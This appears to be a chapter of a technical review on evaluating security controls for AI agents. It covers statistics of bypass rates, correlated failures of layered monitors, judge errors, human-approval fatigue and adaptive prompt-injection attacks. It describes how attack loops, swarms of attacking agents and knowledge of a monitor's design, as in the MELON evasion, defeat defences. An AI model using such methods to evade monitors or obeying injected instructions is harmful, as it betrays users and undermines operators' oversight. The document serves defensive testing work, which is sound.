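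Before measuring anything, their test program requests one action that the policy forbids, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that had not finished starting would look like one that attackers can bypass.

Even when a control checks an action, its policy may be wrong. The tests of *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system that authorises actions by companies' agents, included a deliberately permissive policy. A harmful request received valid authorisation under this policy and went through, although the enforcement code worked correctly.

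### Bypass rates, repeated attempts and sample size

If a control lets through a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a bypass rate of 15% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A control that blocks 85% of attempts may therefore do little against someone who can keep trying. Schneider points out that an attacker with a capable model can run thousands of variations overnight.

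Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker gains less than the formula suggests by resending the same message, and more by learning from each failure. On a small open model, Aljumaily and colleagues found that the most effective of six attack phrasings worked about half the time. They calculated that an attacker making ten attempts with this phrasing would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once by varying the prompt, and a 93.6% chance by resending one prompt.

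The bypass rate is only an estimate, and a small test leaves a wide range of possible values. The table shows what three test results would imply for an attacker with ten independent attempts.

| Test result | Plausible true bypass rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bypasses in 40 trials | 7% to 29% | 52% to 97% |
| 45 bypasses in 300 trials | 11% to 19% | 70% to 89% |
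| No bypass in 300 trials | Up to 1% | Up to 10% |

The first two rows use 95% confidence intervals, and the last uses a 95% upper bound. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after *n* trials without a bypass is 3/*n*. A control with a true bypass rate of 1% would still get through 300 trials without a bypass about 5% of the time, so zero bypasses in 300 trials can't rule that rate out. An attacker with 100 attempts against such a control would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

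The same reasoning applies to false alarms. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a control against unauthorised access, reports none in 1,732 realistic requests and gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false alarm rate. The rule of thumb gives 0.17% because it calculates the bound slightly differently.

Schneider considers 30 to 50 trials enough for a rough estimate on a low-impact branch, but wants a proper calculation for controls where important paths meet. That calculation assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one repeated trial than to 300 independent ones, and they reveal little about other kinds of attack.

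### Controls that fail together

Suppose two controls each let through 15% of attacks. If they fail independently, 2.25% of attacks pass both. If every attack that defeats one also defeats the other, 15% pass both, and the second control adds nothing. Over ten independent attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. The assumption of independence matters more as controls are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases, provided their failures are independent.

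To measure how often attacks bypass both controls in a real pair, the tester can collect the attacks that got past the first control and run them against the second. The joint bypass rate is the first control's bypass rate multiplied by the share of those attacks that also get past the second.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) made this comparison by testing a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that controls should block. One judge missed 59 of the actions. Of those 59, another judge missed 29 and the rules missed seven.

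| Pair | Predicted to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Choosing judges from different vendors did not help much. Improving one control can also fail to improve the combined system. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that had escaped any group of three judges.

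These results support combining controls that work in different ways, but Yang does not claim to show that rules and judges fail independently. Nobody adapted the attacks to the controls, and someone who knew the rules could word a harmful action so that it triggers none of them. The three collections of actions also came from the same project as the rules. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in the one collection they did not target. The failures of rules and judges overlapped considerably more on code snippets from another team.

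Separately built controls can fail on the same cases because some attacks are harder to recognise. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on how he measures it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. In that study, the difficulty of eliciting each behaviour explained 71% of the association between failures, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

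A shared fault can have the same effect without a clever attack, for example when the email assistant's task classifier relies on the source labels. Testing the classifier and the labels separately would not reveal this, so the tester has to remove the labels and check whether the classifier still raises an alarm.

### Errors of the automatic judge

A tester who runs thousands of attacks usually relies on software, called a judge, to decide which ones succeeded. The judge misses some real successes and reports some failures as successes. If it recognises a share *s* of real successes and counts a share *f* of failures as successes, a true success rate *t* will appear as *st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

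*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that misses 10% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. This judge would report a true attack success rate of 5% as 33%, and a true rate of 95% as 87%, so a good control would look much worse than it is. The tester can correct the estimate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *s* − *f*, where *s* is the share of successes the judge correctly identifies and *f* is the share of failures it counts as successes. To estimate *s* and *f*, the tester first needs people to label a sample.

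False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks as successes, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten blocked attempts. A study that counts any flagged attempt as a success would report a break-in that never happened. In an experiment on harmful text, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the calculation allowed for the judge's errors. It recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each target instead of stopping at the first.

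Actions are often easier to judge than text, because software can check which tool call ran and with what arguments. Aljumaily and colleagues checked their automatic rule against 200 attack episodes that two of them labeled by hand. The raters agreed with the rule on 96% to 100% of episodes in each sample, after a first check had led the team to stop counting reading a secret file as a success by itself. Most of the remaining disagreements involved paraphrased or malformed versions of the attacker's request, which the rule tends to miss.

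The tester also has to decide how to count ambiguous answers. One of Yang's judges often sent harmful actions to a human for review. The judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if these referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. An operator should count referrals as catches only if a person is there to review them.

### Four monitors under attack

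Aljumaily and colleagues built a test system with 13 tasks and 12 tools, in which they could weaken each control separately. Five tools only read data. The other seven can cause damage, and each has a severity on a ten-point scale, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a machine's settings. Sending out confidential data scores 10. The harm in an episode is the severity of the worst unauthorised action that ran.

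The study ran the tools, the monitors and the attacker's search for a working call as actual code. In most experiments, it used formulas in place of the language model, the human reviewer and the failures of taint tracking. A separate set of runs used real models.

The executed code included four policy monitors. The weakest checks only whether a tool is on the list for the task. The second also checks arguments such as the recipient or file path, but naively. The third is a hardened version that makes the same kind of check with more protection against tricks. The strictest permits only the specific actions the task requires and restricts where confidential data can go.

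The team tested each monitor on 33 variants of harmful calls that would achieve the attacker's goal if nothing stopped them. Some used a list of recipients where a check might expect one address, and others used a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. The team then tested the monitors in full episodes with two simulated attackers. The first is a persistent attacker that makes up to 25 attempts, tries three variants each time and remembers which ones the monitor blocked. The second is a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in the study's library.

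| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Persistent attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Average harm from compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | 27 | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-specific permissions | 1 | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |

The naive checks stopped nine more variants than the tool list, but both attackers succeeded just as often because they need only one working variant per task. The percentages are shares of 13 tasks. The persistent attacker succeeded on 11 of them against either of the two weaker monitors and on one against the strictest. With so few tasks, the exact figures depend heavily on which ones the team wrote.

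Testing with a single attempt and no varied arguments would not have revealed the difference between the naive and hardened checks, because such attacks succeeded 15% of the time against both in the simulation. A company that tests its monitor with a fixed list of requests could therefore choose the naive version and not notice its weakness until someone tries a different form of the same request. Converting every argument to one standard form before checking it fixes this.

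### Missing rules and failed taint tracking

Aljumaily and colleagues ran their missing-rules experiment with three sets of controls. The first had only the strictest monitor, the second added human approval of severe actions, and the third added taint tracking, which sent milder actions to the reviewer once the agent had read outside content. The table gives the average harm for each.

| Share of rules present | Monitor alone | With approval of severe actions | With approval and taint tracking |
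|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.67 | 4.43 |
| 20% | 7.60 | 7.20 | 6.80 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Requiring approval for severe actions helped only when rules were missing. With every rule in place, the monitor had already blocked all of those actions, so a tester who removed the approval step would wrongly conclude that it was useless. A backup control therefore needs to be tested when the control it backs up has failed.

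Taint tracking was less important when the monitor was strong. As the simulated tracking failed more often, average harm rose from 0.22 to 0.69, the level for the monitor alone, and went no higher. A badly chosen threshold had the same effect, even though taint tracking still worked. Writing a file has a severity of 3, so the system sent file writes in tainted sessions to the reviewer only if the threshold for those sessions was 3 or lower. The benefit disappeared at 5, the next threshold tested.

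Testing taint tracking together with a weaker monitor revealed a dependency. The team used hardened argument checks and sent the reviewer every action with a severity of at least 8, plus milder ones in tainted sessions. Raising the general threshold to 10 looked harmless while taint tracking worked: the compromised model carried out a severe action in 1.5% of episodes, compared with 1.7% before. A similar change cut approval requests by a third in a version with the strictest monitor. But when taint tracking failed completely, the rate of severe actions rose to 7.7% under the new threshold, while it stayed at 1.7% under the old one. The new threshold had made the reviewer depend on taint tracking to catch actions that previously always needed approval.

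### Simulated reviewers and a cap on requests

The study models its reviewer with a formula. A fresh reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a harmful request, and this falls to 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*, where *L* is the average number of approval requests in a harmless task and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the attack. With 0.6 requests per harmless task, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at the start of an attack and 36% after ten earlier attempts and requests.

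Even without fatigue, a reviewer who misses one in ten harmful requests has about a 90% chance of approving at least one out of 22.

A cap on requests stops this accumulation. After a fixed number of requests in an episode, the software automatically denies the rest. The next table gives the results against a compromised model when human approval and taint tracking are the only controls.

| Cap on approval requests | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm | Harmless tasks completed |
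|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

A cap of eight was almost useless, and a cap of one interfered with some legitimate tasks. With the strictest monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action occurred at any cap, and a cap of one lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04. The monitor therefore mattered more than the cap, which seems plausible for real systems too. The individual percentages are less informative because they follow from the assumed 90% chance and fatigue rate.

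*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing a guard that sends its reviewer about five actions a day for approval with one that sends about 500. The second guard's reviewer is likely to approve a harmful request among hundreds of routine ones, even though that guard may look more cautious. The paper therefore treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource.

### Results with real models

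The runs with the two small open models (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) confirmed that a fixed list of attacks can't separate the naive and hardened checks. With the naive and hardened checks respectively, the attacker succeeded in 10% and 9% of episodes on the smaller model, and in 21% and 22% on the larger. No run combined a real model with human approval or taint tracking.

Without a monitor, the smaller model also took an unauthorised action in 40% of episodes that contained no attack. With the strictest monitor, which blocked such actions, the model completed 71% of harmless tasks, up from 50%. In 13% of attack episodes, this model's output was empty or unreadable, and some of those episodes may have hidden an attack, so the measured success rates are lower bounds.

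Tests on real models contradicted the simulation's assumptions that attacks fall on a single scale of strength and that stronger ones work more often. The smaller model obeyed attacks at six supposedly increasing levels of strength 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of the time. A request attributed to the document's owner worked half the time, while an urgent system notice almost never worked. Averaging all six phrasings would give about 14%, which badly underestimates the success rate of an attacker who has found the best one.

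Another assumption in the simulation was that guardrails, the study's term for defences such as prompt warnings, source labels and detectors, weaken as an attacker keeps trying. Under this assumption, every combination of them eventually failed against the persistent attacker. The estimates for real models partly matched this result. With only a warning in the prompt, an attacker who used the best phrasing would succeed within ten attempts on 91% of tasks with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. But with labels and a detector together, the larger model never followed the attacker's instructions.

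The larger model's result shows that the simulated failure of every guardrail came from the assumption of erosion, not from a measurement. It does not show that the detector would resist an adaptive attacker, since nobody tried to optimise an attack against it. Even with no successes in 156 episodes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, or higher if repeated runs of the same 13 tasks are not fully independent.

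### Ablation studies

Many developers use ablation, a simpler form of fault injection in which they switch off one part of a defence and count how many more attacks succeed. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence with three checks on an agent's tool calls. Without the check on whether a call suits the task, 38.95% of direct injections succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded 13.33% of the time without the taint check and 8.89% without the check for altered arguments. These figures suggest which check matters for which attack, but the other two checks stayed on each time, so the tests didn't measure what happens when one attack defeats two checks.

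*Silent Egress* (2026), an ablation of defences against data leaks, found that data leaked in 67% of runs with a warning in the system prompt, down from 100% without it. With 30 runs for each defence, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. The warning is therefore inadequate on its own, but the range is too wide to rank it against another defence with a similar result.

Switching off a control can also be a misleading way to measure what it contributes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied their own gateway in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. The gateway checks text in stages, refers doubtful cases to a classifier and blocks anything still unresolved. When they switched the classifier off, between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions changed, depending on what the gateway then did with the doubtful cases. When they left the classifier on but forced it to give the same verdict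 every time, at most 152 decisions changed.

The two results differ because switching off a stage also changes how text moves through the system. This gateway blocked most doubtful cases whatever the classifier decided, so replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that evaluations of 16 of 19 published layered defences measure the contribution of the parts by removing or isolating them, and that only one fully explains what happens to the text a removed part would have handled. To find out whether a better classifier is worth buying, a developer should try the fixed verdicts first.

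### Planting faults in working systems

Chaos engineering extends fault injection to live systems. Netflix engineers popularised it by causing failures in their own service to see whether it would recover. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents, but it measures whether they still finish their tasks when something breaks, not whether they resist an attacker.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a case closer to security, in which the operators of a production agent system planted violations to see whether the system's own checks would notice them. They started doing this after discovering that 67 checks had been running empty strings for months. Nobody had noticed, because a check that does nothing produces the same clean record as one that finds no problems.

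Ordinary tests often fail to detect that a control has been removed. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) covers 1,084 deliberately altered versions of ten agent workflows, tested over 29,601 runs. The changes included missing restrictions, misdirected tool connections and faulty tools. The baseline test suites detected a removed restriction only 19% to 28% of the time, less often than any other kind of change. An agent with an extra permission can still do its job, so a test that checks only whether the job gets done will pass. The test suite also needs cases in which the agent attempts something forbidden.

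Operators can test human approval in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known bad requests to the reviewers' queue and measuring how many they catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, and slowing the system down or adding reviewers when requests exceed that limit. For the email assistant, the company could plant a request to send a dummy forecast to an outside test account, placed at random among the day's real requests. The software should refuse to send the message even if the employee approves it. Over time, this would give the company its own figure for the share of harmful requests its employees catch, to replace the 90% that Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume.

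## Experiments with adaptive attackers against model-based controls

Aljumaily and colleagues took their attacks on real models from a fixed list, and Yang compared rules and judges without adapting the harmful actions. Tests of this kind can't show how well a control withstands an adaptive attacker.

Research on image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, and many published defences seemed to prevent this. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that some of these defences only hid the gradients, which standard attacks use to find such changes, and that attacks designed for those defences still worked.

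In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly replayed old attacks or run a general-purpose attack algorithm without adjusting it to the defence.

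### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method that produces candidates, using what the scores revealed.

The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out, whereas a static test has only one round of proposing and scoring. For the email assistant, a tester would place a candidate message in a test mailbox, let the assistant process it and record how much of the instruction the assistant carried out. A message that made the assistant open the profit forecast without sending it would score higher than one the assistant ignored, so the tester would develop the higher-scoring message further.

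The study used four versions of the loop. The gradient version uses the model's internals to calculate which changes in wording would help, but it is unreliable on text. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacking model trains on its own successes and failures. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best candidates so far. In the last version, people write the attacks themselves.

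*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacking model succeeds more often when it can learn from earlier attempts. With the same number of queries, the model either made independent attempts or saw each result before writing the next attack. The sequential attacker broke more cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

### What the attacker may know

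Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe all of its internal computation. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the lowest level, only the final output. Anyone can get full access to an open-weight model by downloading it.

Besides the attacker's access to the model, a test has to specify what the attacker knows about the defence and the user's task, what feedback the attacker gets after each attempt, and how many attempts are allowed. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. The attacker usually saw the user's latest message and the original content it was replacing, and sometimes, after an attempt, the full record of the agent's actions. An outsider who emails the assistant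 would normally see much less.

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attackers' computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography gets from hard computations.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

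The table gives the results for the defences most relevant to agents. The rates are shares of attacked tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
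| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The first two defences had looked strong on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, where the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Both remind the model of the user's task, on the assumption that it goes wrong because it loses track of that task. A successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, so a reminder of the task does not help against it.

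AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while an attacker who could practise on the model itself succeeded 96% of the time. The emails from the competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues succeeded 32% of the time, though on different tasks.

After every attempt, the attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which is more information than an outsider without a copy of the detector would normally have. Many successful messages resembled ordinary office instructions. A detector that reads such a message without its context can't block it without also blocking a lot of harmless mail. An attack that needed fewer resources had less success against PIGuard. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a 28.0% success rate with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, a setting in which PIGuard had blocked every static attack.

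These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks, models and attacks varied. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They checked every success by hand, because an attacker that optimises against an automatic judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the defence.

### How much knowledge of the defence is worth

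Most adaptive tests let the attacker both practise against the defence and know its design. The experiment on MELON separates these two advantages. MELON first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool outputs and runs the model again. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the outside text and raises an alarm.

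An attacker who knew nothing about this arrangement still succeeded on 76% of tasks. The search found, by trial and error, messages that took effect in the normal run but not in the second. An attacker who knew the published method in full quickly learned to make the injected instruction depend on which run the model was in, and succeeded on 95%.

MELON protected 24% of tasks while its design was secret and 5% once the attacker knew it, a difference of 19 percentage points. These figures come from one defence, so they can't predict how much protection another operator would lose from a leak. They are still a reason to report both rates for any control, because a single rate doesn't show how much of the protection depends on keeping the design secret.

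MELON depends on an injected instruction acting the same way in both runs. A developer could try to repair MELON by varying the second task so that an attacker cannot recognise it, but would then have to repeat the test against an attacker who knows about the variation.

### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences that both the search algorithm and the participants attacked, the algorithm succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Pooling hundreds of people gives them an advantage over one algorithm, but an operator still could not have treated a failed automated attack as evidence that people would fail too.

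Automated attackers improved considerably within a year. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, found working attacks in more scenarios than human participants had in a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Its training had not included those scenarios.

Old human-written attacks have become much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This result covers only recorded attacks, so it doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could practise on the new models.

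### Nine ways to protect a secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) tested how long defences last under a sustained attack. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them by conversation. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, then rewrote the five most successful for the next round. It also tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

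The team made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. With no defence, the model revealed the full prompt within the first 25 rounds. The table shows results for seven of the other configurations in campaigns of up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input filter with fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
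| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Explicit priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter in ordinary code | No leak in 500 |
| All of these defences combined | No leak in 500 |

A short test would have missed most of the leakage. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the defence with rules on both sides had leaked no more than a fragment of its instructions. Breakthroughs came suddenly after long periods in which almost nothing leaked, so a run of failed attacks did not mean the attacker had run out of ideas. The exact ranking of the defences is less reliable, because each number of rounds seems to come from a single campaign.

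The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included the filter. However, they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. The reported 15,000 would match three runs of one configuration.

A more serious problem with the leak count is that the scoring software and the filter both looked for exact matches. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the reply could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The result therefore shows only that no secret got out word for word. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A tester can reduce it by scoring with a different method from the one the control uses.

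The ninth configuration combined every defence except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret counts 0.30. This qualifies the paper's main conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Each defence broke when used alone, but when they were combined, exact matching found none of the three secrets leaked in full. However, Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors, so an operator can't assume that a combination will hold against a stronger attacker.

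The study tested whether a chatbot would reveal secrets to its own user, not whether text in an email could make an agent take a harmful action. An output filter suits the first problem because the secrets are a short list of known strings. The profit forecast is harder to protect this way, since the assistant could round the figures or describe them in words, and a request to delete a folder may contain no secret for the filter to catch. Swept AI, which produced the study with the University of Michigan, sells the kind of testing the paper recommends. The paper's advice to keep secrets out of prompts does not depend on the experiment, because a chatbot can't reveal a secret it was never given.

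### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models with a stronger attacker. In November 2026, they reported results for 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent had tools from two unrelated fields, but the user's task needed tools from only one field. The attacker could add text to the last tool response and had to make the agent call a particular tool from the other field with the right arguments. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure.

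The attacker consisted of eight teams of two agents. Each agent could test 20 candidates, so the attacker had 320 queries per scenario. The agents saw how close each candidate came to the goal, consulted a leaderboard of the best attempts and left notes for one another. Each team started with a strategy, usually one that had worked on an older Gemini model.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The first two columns count only the first 150 queries.

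| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

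The last three are open-weight models. They resisted almost nothing, despite good results on general tests of ability.

The results in Gemini 4 Argon's row depend heavily on the choice of attacker. It resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 scenarios, which by the rule of three would put its true failure rate below about 3%. Against the stronger attacker, it failed in 13 scenarios after the same number of queries and in 34 after the full budget. The 3% bound applies only to the weaker attacker, and no number of further trials with that attacker would have revealed the difference.

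Even the stronger attacker in these runs could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next. In a separate test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacker began with no stored strategies. The model resisted in 35% of scenarios when no strategies were saved, but in only 5% when the attacker could save and reuse what worked. A real attacker could learn this way by targeting many companies that use the same assistant.

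Feedback also helped the weaker attacker. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when that attacker could read its reasoning. Operators should therefore keep an agent's reasoning out of replies and error messages that outsiders can see.

Two conditions limit how far these figures apply to deployed products. Google DeepMind switched off the safety classifiers and other defences outside its models, so the test measured only the models' own resistance. The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls. A model that would refuse to send out a password may still record a blood pressure reading on an attacker's instruction, which the test counts as a failure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to find out whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source even when the action looks harmless. They add that an attacker might combine several innocent-looking steps to cause harm,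 but the experiment did not test such sequences.

They also ran a small test with the outside defences on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and about 25 queries, they broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%) on Gemini 3.6 Flash, far below the 99% attack success rate against the same model in the main experiment. However, the attacker was weaker, the budget smaller and the tasks different, so the gap does not show how much the outside defences helped.

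### Training models on adaptive attacks

Developers can use the same attackers to train their models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a changing group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As each side improved, the other had to adapt. GPT-Red successfully attacked OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and the company used it to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model yet. Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness "far from solved".

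A larger collection of successful attacks does not necessarily make better training material. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith broke 69% of practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. Researchers then trained a copy of the same small model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that were not in either collection. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other on 11. That difference could be due to chance, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons.

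The researchers suspect that much of the larger collection was one trick in different words. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. After two small models were trained with it, static attacks worked on them less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their messages over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots.

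An attacker can achieve a high success rate with one technique while leaving others untried, which is a problem for testers as well as trainers. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, therefore count how many of 34 known injection techniques succeed at least once. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the attacker that broke the most AgentDojo scenarios succeeded with 21 techniques. Their own attacker broke about half as many scenarios but succeeded with 31.

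According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only in 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had not fully exploited this weakness. An operator should therefore test each major technique separately, as well as running one open-ended test.

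### Developers' figures for repeated attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates after several attempts as well as after one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed results. It reports results against adaptive attackers separately for coding, computer use and browsing, because the same model can be much safer in one setting than in another.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat quotes an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 independent attempts at 17.8% would have broken practically all of them. Some scenarios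 must have been much harder than others, so the 200-attempt rate could not have been predicted from the single-attempt rate alone.

Later models did better on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures Anthropic published in July.

| Model | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
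| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

The July figures involve repeated attempts but not adaptation. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's public competition, so 15 attempts means 15 recorded attacks, with no attack revised after the previous one fails. The figures also come from a company comparing its own products with its competitors'. In them, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 did hardly better than GPT-5.5 despite its training against GPT-Red, which fits poorly with OpenAI's claims for the model. Wallace and colleagues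 report high robustness on OpenAI's own evaluations, so the benefit of that training seems to depend on the test.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates this result in its headline, because the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be around 2%, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

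Gemini 4 Argon did much better in Gray Swan's tests than against the swarm. On Gray Swan's tracker, it failed 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result of any model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The swarm broke it in 34% of scenarios. Both figures can be correct because the swarm had over 20 times as many attempts, learned from each one and pursued harmless goals.

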